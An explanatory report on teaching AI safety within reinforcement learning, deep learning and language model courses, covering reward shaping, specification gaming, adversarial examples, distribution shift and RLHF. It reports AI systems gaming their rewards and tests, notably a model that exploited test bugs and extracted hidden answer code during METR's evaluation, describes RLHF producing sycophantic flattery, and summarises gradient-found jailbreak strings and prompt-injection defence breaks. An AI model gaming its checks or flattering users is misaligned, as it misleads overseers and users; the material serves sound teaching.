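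If the 3-point bonus is a difference in potential, the bicycle loses 3 points on the return trip. The round trip then loses 2 points overall, as it did without the bonus. In general, when γ = 1, the potential of each state on a loop is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero.

Discounting makes the cancellation slightly harder to see. For a loop from A to B and back, the extra rewards add up to

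[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(A) − Φ(B)] = −(1 − γ²)Φ(A)

The potential of B cancels out. If the agent repeats the loop forever, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(A). They add up to the same total on any other route from A, provided the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, so they give the agent no reason to favour one route over another.

In the boat race, the designer could remove the buoy's point and give the buoy a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. At γ = 0.95, moving to the buoy gives a reward of 0.95. Moving away gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.95 because it comes one step later. The loop now has a discounted return of 0, while finishing still has a return of 7.74. A more helpful potential would rise along the course, so that the boat received some reward on the way.

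The full proof is short enough for a lecture. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The best Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

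Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the same task with reward R + F. Its Q-values are the old ones minus Φ(s), and Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so the best action in each state stays the same. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the new reward is also nearly optimal for the old one. Parr (2024) tells students in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown, that any extra reward of a different form changes the best policy in some task.

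### What shaping leaves wrong

The theorem shows that shaping does not change the optimal policy for R, whether or not R is what the designer wanted. If the buoy's point is part of R, the boat will still circle even with perfectly designed shaping. Instructors may need to repeat this for students who have just followed the proof, because "the optimal policy does not change" sounds like a safety guarantee.

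Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent that starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. A potential can therefore guide early exploration, but it can't correct the goal. Parr warns that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same.

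Programming mistakes can also break the guarantee. After T steps, the extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the code ends an episode in a state whose potential isn't zero, the first term remains. A boat that sinks just before the finish line could then keep the points for its progress. An instructor could plant this mistake in the starter code and ask students to find it.

Knox notes that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the agent stores a separate value for each state. Deep reinforcement learning estimates values with a neural network instead. Shaping still leaves the task's best policy unchanged, but the network may learn a different policy with shaping than without it.

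### The usual examples

The best-known teaching example also involves a boat. Researchers trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, using its score as the reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

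*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. In OpenAI's slightly different account, the points were the game's score, and nobody added them to help the agent learn. If somebody had added the points to a reward for finishing, turning them into potentials would remove the loop. If the points are the whole reward, the designer first has to write a reward for finishing. Students could read both descriptions and explain which repair fits each.

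Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collected about 60 cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

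The most useful source for a lab is *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which provides nine small open-source environments. Each has a visible reward and a separate performance measure that the agent does not observe. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one tile as by driving laps. The default penalty is 1 point per step, so the back-and-forth agent gains 1 point every two steps, as the boat at the buoy does. The hidden measure tracks the agent's net progress around the track, which is zero.

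In another of these environments, an agent has to keep tomatoes watered and earns points for the number that look watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Potential-based shaping can't fix this reward, because the reward depends on what the agent sees rather than on whether the tomatoes are watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps on each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden measure where it differed from that reward. The researchers say they expected this, since neither algorithm can work out what the designer meant. The result is a good demonstration for students, but it is not evidence that these algorithms are unusually unsafe.

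One environment produces a bad result even though its reward is correct. An agent can walk straight to gold worth 50 points, or first drink whisky worth 5 points, which makes it act randomly most of the time. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of each state as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so its estimates ignore the whisky's effect and the agent drinks it. Sarsa, which courses usually teach alongside Q-learning, learns from the actions the agent actually takes, so the agent avoids the whisky. A class that already compares the two algorithms could add this example with almost no extra work. The off-switch environment, which is related to the off-switch game from introductory AI, also suits this lecture.

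### Would more care have prevented it?

These examples are slightly silly, so students may conclude that whoever wrote the reward was careless. In individual cases this is often true. The Lego reward, for example, should also have required the red block to be the right way up and to line up with the top of the blue one.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the error usually comes from an assumption the designer didn't notice making. Designers make more such assumptions as tasks become more complex. A stronger algorithm may also find an intricate loophole that a weaker one missed, so a reward that passes every test now can fail with a better agent. This argument is good but mostly a prediction, and a sceptical student could fairly ask whether competent people really make these mistakes.

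Knox and his colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher total. This can happen when a function gives, say, 1 point for each stretch of road and subtracts 1 for a crash. A car that drives four stretches and then crashes gets 3 points, while a parked car gets 0.

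Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked reinforcement learning experts to write a reward for a simple world in which an agent needs food and water. According to Knox's lecture, 53 per cent submitted rewards whose best policies did badly when the food and water were far apart, and 68 per cent had fitted their reward too closely to one training set-up. Most experts (83 per cent) had ranked the states by desirability and given better states higher rewards without properly working out what those rewards would add up to, which was also the error made by the designer of the boat race.

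The experts were doing a notebook exercise and might have taken more care with a real product. But in a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, so the exercise was probably close to normal practice.

Still, the driving result partly supports the students who ask for more care, since comparing two outcomes was enough to expose the fault. But that care has to take the form of a procedure. Before training anything, students should write down a good outcome, a harmless one and a bad one, calculate the return of each, and check that the returns rank them in that order.

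### A current case: how to score a cheat

The boat and block examples are old and small, so a course should add a recent case. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model attempted over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

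The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

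| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice.

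Students can see the effect in a small example. Suppose a model attempts a ten-hour task 20 times, solves it honestly eight times, cheats six times and fails six times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the cheating runs are left out. If the model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, this task is beyond that horizon only when cheating counts as failure.

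The case is a fairly good answer to the charge of carelessness, because METR specialises in designing such tests and was looking for cheating. It doesn't show which training reward, if any, taught the model to behave this way. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. An instructor should therefore present the case as a system gaming its test and leave the cause open for discussion.

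### What courses and textbooks do now

In the standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against rewarding subgoals as soon as they introduce rewards. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. Section 17.4, on designing rewards, is in the last chapter, which a course that follows the book in order may never reach. Hahsler, at Southern Methodist University, has turned that section into a separate lecture, *Reward Engineering*.

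*Reward*, a March 2025 lecture on reward design at Edinburgh (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), covered shaping, RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning and the reward hypothesis, which claims that maximising a sum of numerical rewards can express everything we mean by goals. The hypothesis is a good place to introduce misspecification, because students can ask whether a suitable reward exists before they ask whether anyone can write it. At Loyola Marymount University, *Practical RL* warns about the "Cobra Effect", named after the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras.

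The RLHF assignments in Stanford's CS234 are valuable, but they may not ask students to find a fault in a reward they wrote themselves. These examples show that the topic fits a reinforcement learning course, but they do not establish that most courses teach it, because courses that put a lecture on rewards online are not a random sample.

Knox's lecture is the closest to a ready-made exercise. Students design a reward for an agent that should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A penalty of 1 point per step works, but a reward of 1 point for each step towards the goal does not. Knox asks whether an agent that maximises the second reward would ever stop. For discussion classes, Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) uses CoastRunners and asks how engineers could detect and prevent specification gaming in real systems. That question is too broad to mark fairly unless students also have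 a specific reward to examine.

### Turning it into a graded lab

The boat race can fill one lab and one homework. Students complete the table of returns by hand, then train the boat at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.95 and use value iteration to explain any circling. They then replace the buoy's point with a potential-based reward and show that circling adds nothing to the return.

In the last part, pairs of students write a reward for a harder race, with other boats to avoid. They hand it to another pair, who look for a policy that earns a high return but that no race organiser would accept. The first pair then repair the reward and explain what they had assumed. Most of the marks should go to the explanation. If the instructor marks only how well the boat races, students will adjust the reward values until one boat does well on one course, as many of the experts did. The final test should therefore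 use a longer course and a different discount factor, and students should know this in advance.

A short question in a supervised exam can check whether each student understood the calculation. Suppose the buoy now gives 2 points every third step, starting immediately, and γ is 0.9. The loop is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9³), or 7.38, and finishing is still worth 5.90, so the boat will circle. For the remaining marks, students propose a change that would make the boat finish, then name a change to the race course or the discount that would make their fix fail.

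## Deep learning: adversarial examples and distribution shift

Deep learning courses have taught one safety topic, adversarial examples, for about ten years. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. One of the best-known university courses on neural networks included them by 2016. Courses seem to have given less time to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, which can occur without an attacker. Both topics rely on mathematics that students already know, so a teacher can add a good deal of safety content just by changing how the course treats them.

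### The first two papers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. For each image x, they looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f choose a particular wrong label l:

minimise the size of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel staying between 0 and 1

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that every image tested could be changed so that a network misclassified it, usually in a way people could hardly see. In the paper's best-known figure, the network AlexNet labels a column of altered photographs "ostrich".

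Random noise does far less damage than changes computed to fool a particular classifier. When the researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51 per cent right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the classifier they were made for to zero. Images made for one digit classifier also fooled others, which misclassified between 2 and 87 per cent of them, depending on the pair. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a model he has no access to by using images made for his own.

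The search was too slow for most courses. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a one-line formula.

### Many small changes in the same direction

The formula is easiest to understand for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most e. To lower the score as much as possible, he lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one:

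largest change in the score = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 weights averaging 0.05 in size and e = 0.1, the score moves by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 5. If the model is a logistic regression and the original score was 2, the probability it assigns to the correct label falls from 88 per cent to 5 per cent.

If the attacker instead chose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight exactly 0.05 in size, the score would typically move by 0.1 × 0.05 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the effect of the attack but increases the effect of random changes by only 41 per cent, so a model's performance on noisy images is a poor guide to its performance under attack.

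For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + e × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the training loss, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. Students have already used backpropagation to change the weights and lower the loss. Here they leave the weights alone and change the pixels to raise it.

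It is easy to leave the sign function out of the fast gradient sign method. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a free collection of attacks, prints the formula without it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, treats the version without the sign as a separate method that does not limit the change to any one pixel. If two pixels have gradients of 4 and 0.01 and e is 0.1, the sign method changes both by 0.1, while the other changes them by 0.4 and 0.001. An instructor could omit the sign from the starter code and ask students why some pixels look wrong.

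On handwritten digits with e = 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the attacked images and a neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent. The attack succeeds less often on large photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports an error rate of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, over a wide range of e.

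Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The argument is exact for logistic regression but disputed for deep networks. Many deep networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a step in the attack's direction crosses more of these pieces than a step in a random direction. The paper argues that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion may be too strong, because the slope could change very little from one piece to the next. Still, instructors should present the linear explanation as a hypothesis and the attack as something students can check for themselves.

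### Training against the attack

The usual defence is to attack the model during training. In its general form, this is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of J(θ, x + r, y) over all r with no pixel change above e ]

The inner maximum is the strongest attack on the current network. The designer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that attack, and the two steps repeat throughout training. The true maximum is too hard to compute for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues approximated it with one step of their method. They counted the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked images equally.

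Adversarial training reduced the network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, while training on random noise left it between 86 and 91 per cent. The defence was far from complete, since when an attack succeeded, the network was still 81.4 per cent confident on average in its wrong answer.

Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, reducing one network's error from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent. On harder images, it usually lowers ordinary accuracy. In 2017, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT made the attack stronger by replacing the single step with a series of smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, training against this attack reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 95 to 87 per cent, and the network classified only about 46 per cent of attacked images correctly.

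An example adapted from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2018) shows why making a classifier robust to attack can lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by one strong feature, +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which is correct 95 per cent of the time. It can also use 100 weak features, each averaging +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it has the correct sign 99.9 per cent of the time. If the animal is a cat, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can move that average from about +0.3 to −0.3, but can only reduce a strong feature of +1 to +0.4, which leaves its sign unchanged.

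| Features used | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| One strong feature | 95% | 95% |

A designer who expects no attacks should use the weak features, but the strong feature makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about 5 per cent of images come from an attacker. Calculating this threshold makes students ask how often anyone would attack the system, which they can't work out from the accuracy figures alone.

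### Textbooks, slides and CS231n

*Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, was the main textbook of the period. It covers adversarial training in its chapter on regularisation, the set of methods for helping a model do well on new data. The reading list for Boston University's *Deep Learning* course (2025) includes two newer books, both dated 2023. *Dive into Deep Learning*, by Zhang, Lipton, Li and Smola, defines the main types of distribution shift and explains how to correct for some of them. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* discusses adversarial examples in a late chapter on why deep learning works, and value alignment in the final chapter, on ethics.

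Slides probably did more than textbooks to spread the topic. In Oslo, Solberg (2019) told students in *Network visualizaton and adverserial fooling* that there was no good text on the subject and pointed them to a lecture by Goodfellow. Arulraj (2019) based a Georgia Tech class, *Adversarial Training*, on Goodfellow's slides. In 2023, Hacettepe University in Turkey borrowed from the same talk and from Stanford's CS231n.

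Stanford's CS231n teaches deep learning through computer vision. In 2015, its first year, the course had a lecture on visualising networks, but the schedule did not mention adversarial examples. By February 2016, the schedule listed "adversarial fooling examples" in that lecture. The 2017 *Schedule and Syllabus* includes the topic in one lecture and adds a guest lecture by Goodfellow two weeks later. In 2022 and 2023, the topic was again only part of one lecture.

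| Year | Adversarial examples on the schedule | Other topics in the same lecture |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Not mentioned | Not applicable |
| 2016 | Part of one lecture | Visualisation, style transfer |
| 2017 | Part of one lecture and a guest lecture | Visualisation, style transfer |
| 2022–2024 | Part of one lecture | Visualisation, style transfer |
| 2025–2026 | Part of one lecture | Object detection, segmentation, visualisation, style transfer |

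Stanford CS231n's *Schedule* for 2026 still lists adversarial examples, as one of six items in the lecture on 28 April. If each item in an 80-minute lecture gets equal time, the course spent about 107 minutes on the topic in 2017 and spends about 13 now.

The increase in lectures on generative models, from one in 2017 to two today, is only part of the reason. In 2024, Stanford CS231n still had a separate lecture on visualisation and adversarial examples, between video understanding and self-supervised learning. In 2025, the course merged that material into the object detection lecture and used the slot for a lecture on training large models across many machines.

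The homework has probably changed more. Stanford CS231n's *Assignment 3* (2021) had students produce "fooling images" as part of a question worth 15 points. Neither *Assignment 3* (2024) nor *Assignment 3* (2025) includes the question, and the 2025 version has students build a diffusion model, which generates images from noise. The question may have moved to the second assignment, since a student's notes on the 2022 course, *Assignments*, record a move from the second assignment to the third. The University of Washington still set the question in winter 2024, but by spring 2026 its last assignment covered transformers and diffusion, with RLHF for extra credit.

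Other courses have kept more of the topic than CS231n has. The University of Massachusetts taught adversarial examples in its neural networks course in 2018, and on 2 April 2026 its *COMPSCI 682 Neural Networks* covered them in a lecture shared with style transfer and texture synthesis. Stanford's other deep learning course, CS230, also still covers them. A department that relies on CS231n's current material should check how much of the topic its students get.

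### Why adversarial examples were easy to adopt

Instructors had little to prepare because they had a one-line formula for the attack and a memorable example, in which a network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda but labels it a gibbon after a change too small to see. The CleverHans library let students run the attack with one function call. An assignment that Georgia Tech copied from CS231n uses a small network that runs on an ordinary CPU. The work is easy to mark because the attack either changes the label or doesn't.

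Adversarial examples also fitted into existing lectures on visualisation. Students compute the gradient with respect to the image to show which pixels affect a network's output, and making a fooling image requires the same gradient. Czech Technical University's *CNN Visualization and Adversarial Patterns* (2020) teaches both in one lab because they "share very similar techniques". Solberg called the whole Oslo lecture "making new use of gradients". An instructor who already taught visualisation could add adversarial examples without removing a topic or learning a new method.

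The problem attracted researchers because it produced a steady supply of papers and student projects. Anyone could test a new defence on public images, and someone else could publish a stronger attack that broke it. It also helped that Goodfellow co-wrote both founding papers and the textbook, and lectured on the subject. His guest lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), came seven months before the one at Stanford.

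Distribution shift had fewer of these advantages. It has no equally famous picture, and a realistic exercise needs data from two settings. The CS231n schedules for 2015 to 2017, 2025 and 2026 don't list it. Georgia Tech came closer in 2021, with a slide headed "Robustness" that cites Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. Their 2019 benchmark tests classifiers on images with blur, noise, fog and other ordinary damage.

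### When the data change

A change in the mix of inputs can raise a model's error even if the model gets no worse at anything. Suppose a car's camera system misclassifies 5 per cent of images from dry roads and 30 per cent of images from snowy ones. Its overall error depends on the weather:

90 per cent dry, 10 per cent snow: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

half dry, half snow: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

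A company that tested the system only in the first location would measure an error of 7.5 per cent and might sell it in the second. Reporting the error separately for each kind of weather would show the problem.

This is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs x become more or less common but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y | x), stays the same. A stop sign is still a stop sign in the snow. The company can correct its estimate by giving each test image a weight:

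weight = how common such images are in the new place ÷ how common they were in the old one

Suppose the old test set had 900 dry images with 45 errors and 100 snowy images with 30 errors. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.56 for dry images and 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 for snowy ones. The weighted number of errors is 45 × 0.56 + 30 × 5, or about 175 out of 1,000, which gives the correct error rate of 17.5 per cent without any new labels.

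Reweighting has a cost, because a few images now determine most of the answer. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here, the 1,000 weighted images are worth about as much as 360 unweighted ones. If only ten of the original images had shown snow, the full set would be worth about 40. With no snowy images, calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, so the company would have to collect some.

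Designers can also use the weights in training, but this often helps less than expected in deep learning, because a large network may fit every training image perfectly and leave no errors to reweight. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found in 2019 that weights affected such networks early in training but much less later.

In label shift, the labels become more or less common but the inputs that go with each label, p(x | y), stay the same. Suppose a hospital trains a model when 10 per cent of its patients have pneumonia. The model flags 90 per cent of the sick patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. During an outbreak, it flags 34 per cent of all patients. If q is the new share who are sick, then

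0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.34

so q is 0.3. Sick patients should now get a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 and healthy ones 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78. A patient to whom the model gave a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia now has a chance of about 49 per cent, assuming that the original probabilities were accurate. The hospital could work all this out before anyone had confirmed a single new diagnosis.

The calculation fails if the model flags sick and healthy patients equally often, because the share it flags then does not depend on q. It also fails if the hospital has bought a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy. Flags would rise without an outbreak, and the equation would give a wrong answer with no sign of error. Only new labelled cases can distinguish a scanner change from an outbreak, so students should learn to check a small sample by hand before trusting the weights.

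Reweighting does not help against adversarial examples either. Szegedy and colleagues describe them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds, so the old data contain almost none to reweight.

### Safety or technique

CS231n's 2021 assignment presented fooling images as an example of "applications of image gradients", along with maps of which pixels matter. In Georgia Tech's copy of the assignment, students stop when the network gives the wrong label. A student can get full marks without considering who would want to fool a classifier, so an audit should label the exercise "technique only".

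Some researchers did connect adversarial examples to safety. Goodfellow presented the material from the Berkeley talk at a 2016 workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) covers these attacks as a safety problem. Some instructors made the connection too. A 2019 machine learning course at the University of Washington included slides on how altered road signs could mislead a self-driving car and on the lack of any reliable defence. In 2018, the University of Toronto gave students a list of defences that had failed, including several they might have expected to work, such as dropout and adding noise.

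Without that link, students are likely to misunderstand the limit e. The designer chooses it to make the mathematics manageable, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could just knock the sign over. A network trained against tiny changes to every pixel may have no protection against a sticker or a dirty lens. As with a faulty reward, the designer has optimised a stated objective that differs from the real one.

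The exercise is still useful despite this criticism, because the small changes reveal how a network reaches its answers even if no criminal would use them. But students should learn whether they are studying how a network reaches its answers or how a criminal would attack it. Swarthmore College's autumn 2026 security course starts with threat models, which specify what an attacker knows, can do and wants. It assigns Goodfellow and colleagues' paper a week later.

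A core course can use that order without adding a lecture. For example, the fooling-image question could be about a bank that reads handwritten amounts on cheques. Students first write down what a forger could change and whether he can see the bank's model. They then measure the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, with and without the attack, and calculate the share of forged cheques above which the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes. Finally, they test both networks on digits photographed with their own phones, which adds distribution shift to the same assignment. The bank might still choose the ordinary network and have a person check every large cheque, and a student who supports that choice with the right numbers should get full marks.

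### Where robustness research stands in 2026

Researchers have made classifiers much harder to fool, but they have not solved the original problem. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that classified about 94 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and about 74 per cent under a standard set of attacks. Mądry's network was about 46 per cent accurate in 2017 against a weaker set, so progress has been greater than the difference between the two figures. These results apply only to small images and to changes below a fixed limit.

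Much of the newer work concerns language models. Attackers can't change text by tiny amounts as they can pixels, so in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tested them. They found strings of near-nonsense that made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, and some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights they couldn't access. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against such attacks and against prompt injection. They adapted their attack to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

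## Language model courses: RLHF as alignment or as capability

The word "alignment" probably comes up more in language processing courses than in any other core course, usually in a lecture on RLHF. Some instructors present RLHF as an attempt to get a model to do what people want, with known failure modes, while others present it as the step that turns a text predictor into a useful product. The mathematics is the same either way, and students need it to see where the failures come from.

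### From examples to comparisons

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. UC Berkeley's *Post-training* (2026), a lecture for the graduate course CS288, gives the example of a model that is asked to translate a sentence about a hippopotamus into Chinese and responds with another instruction, to translate a sentence about a giraffe.

Instruction tuning corrects this with supervised examples. People write requests and good responses, and the model learns to predict each response y from its request x:

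loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token, or word fragment, of the response. This is the pretraining loss, except that it includes only the response tokens. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

Yang (2026), in *Post-training*, a lecture for Stanford's CS224N, points out two limits of training on supervised examples. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no single right answer. The loss also penalises every wrong token equally, so the penalty for calling a fantasy series a musical is the same as for calling it an adventure, which is nearly right.

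RLHF therefore uses comparisons. For InstructGPT, people ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r that agrees with these rankings. It does so through the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

| Reward gap, r_A − r_B | Predicted preference for A |
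|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Training minimises −log P for the response that people preferred. If the reward model scores that response 1 point above the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a response is good. If both responses to a medical question are false, the more convincing one still gets the higher score.

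### The objective and its penalty

The developer then trains the language model π to earn a high reward without moving too far from π_ref, the model it started as:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × E[log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))]

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has drifted, and β sets the weight of the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, according to Berkeley's slides, a model might repeat "Excellent!" 100 times because the reward model happens to give that word a high score.

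The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Students can use this formula to see how a model becomes sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The starting model mentions the flaw in 80 per cent of its responses and only praises the plan in the other 20 per cent. Raters prefer the praise in 73 per cent of comparisons, so its reward is 1 point higher.

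| β | How often the trained model praises the plan |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

Raters favoured the criticism in more than a quarter of comparisons, but at β = 0.1 the user will almost never hear it, even though the reward model predicted the raters' choices exactly. A larger β keeps more of the criticism, but if the raters had preferred criticism and the starting model had usually flattered, a larger β would also slow the improvement.

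Over-optimisation of the reward model is a different failure, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses falls. It can occur even without training. A developer can generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. Suppose one response in 100 is bad, but the reward model scores it above every good response. The user then gets a bad response 1 per cent of the time with n = 1, 15 per cent with n = 16 and 63 per cent with n = 100. An instructor who can't afford to have students train a model could use best-of-n sampling for a lab.

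### The shortcut

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best model gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities for the preferred response y_w and the rejected one y_l:

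loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x)])

Here σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a gap into a probability. In the business plan example at β = 0.5, the probability of praise rises by a factor of 3.24 and that of criticism falls to 0.44 of its old value. Then 0.5 × (log 3.24 − log 0.44) is 1, the gap we started with. DPO is meant to produce the same flattering model as RLHF with less computation.

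DPO is easier to set as homework because students don't have to generate responses during training. The drawback for teaching safety is that students can't watch a separate reward score rise while the responses get worse.

### Rewards from checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can replace the raters. It gives a reward of 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct, or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Courses call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for it, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average:

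advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

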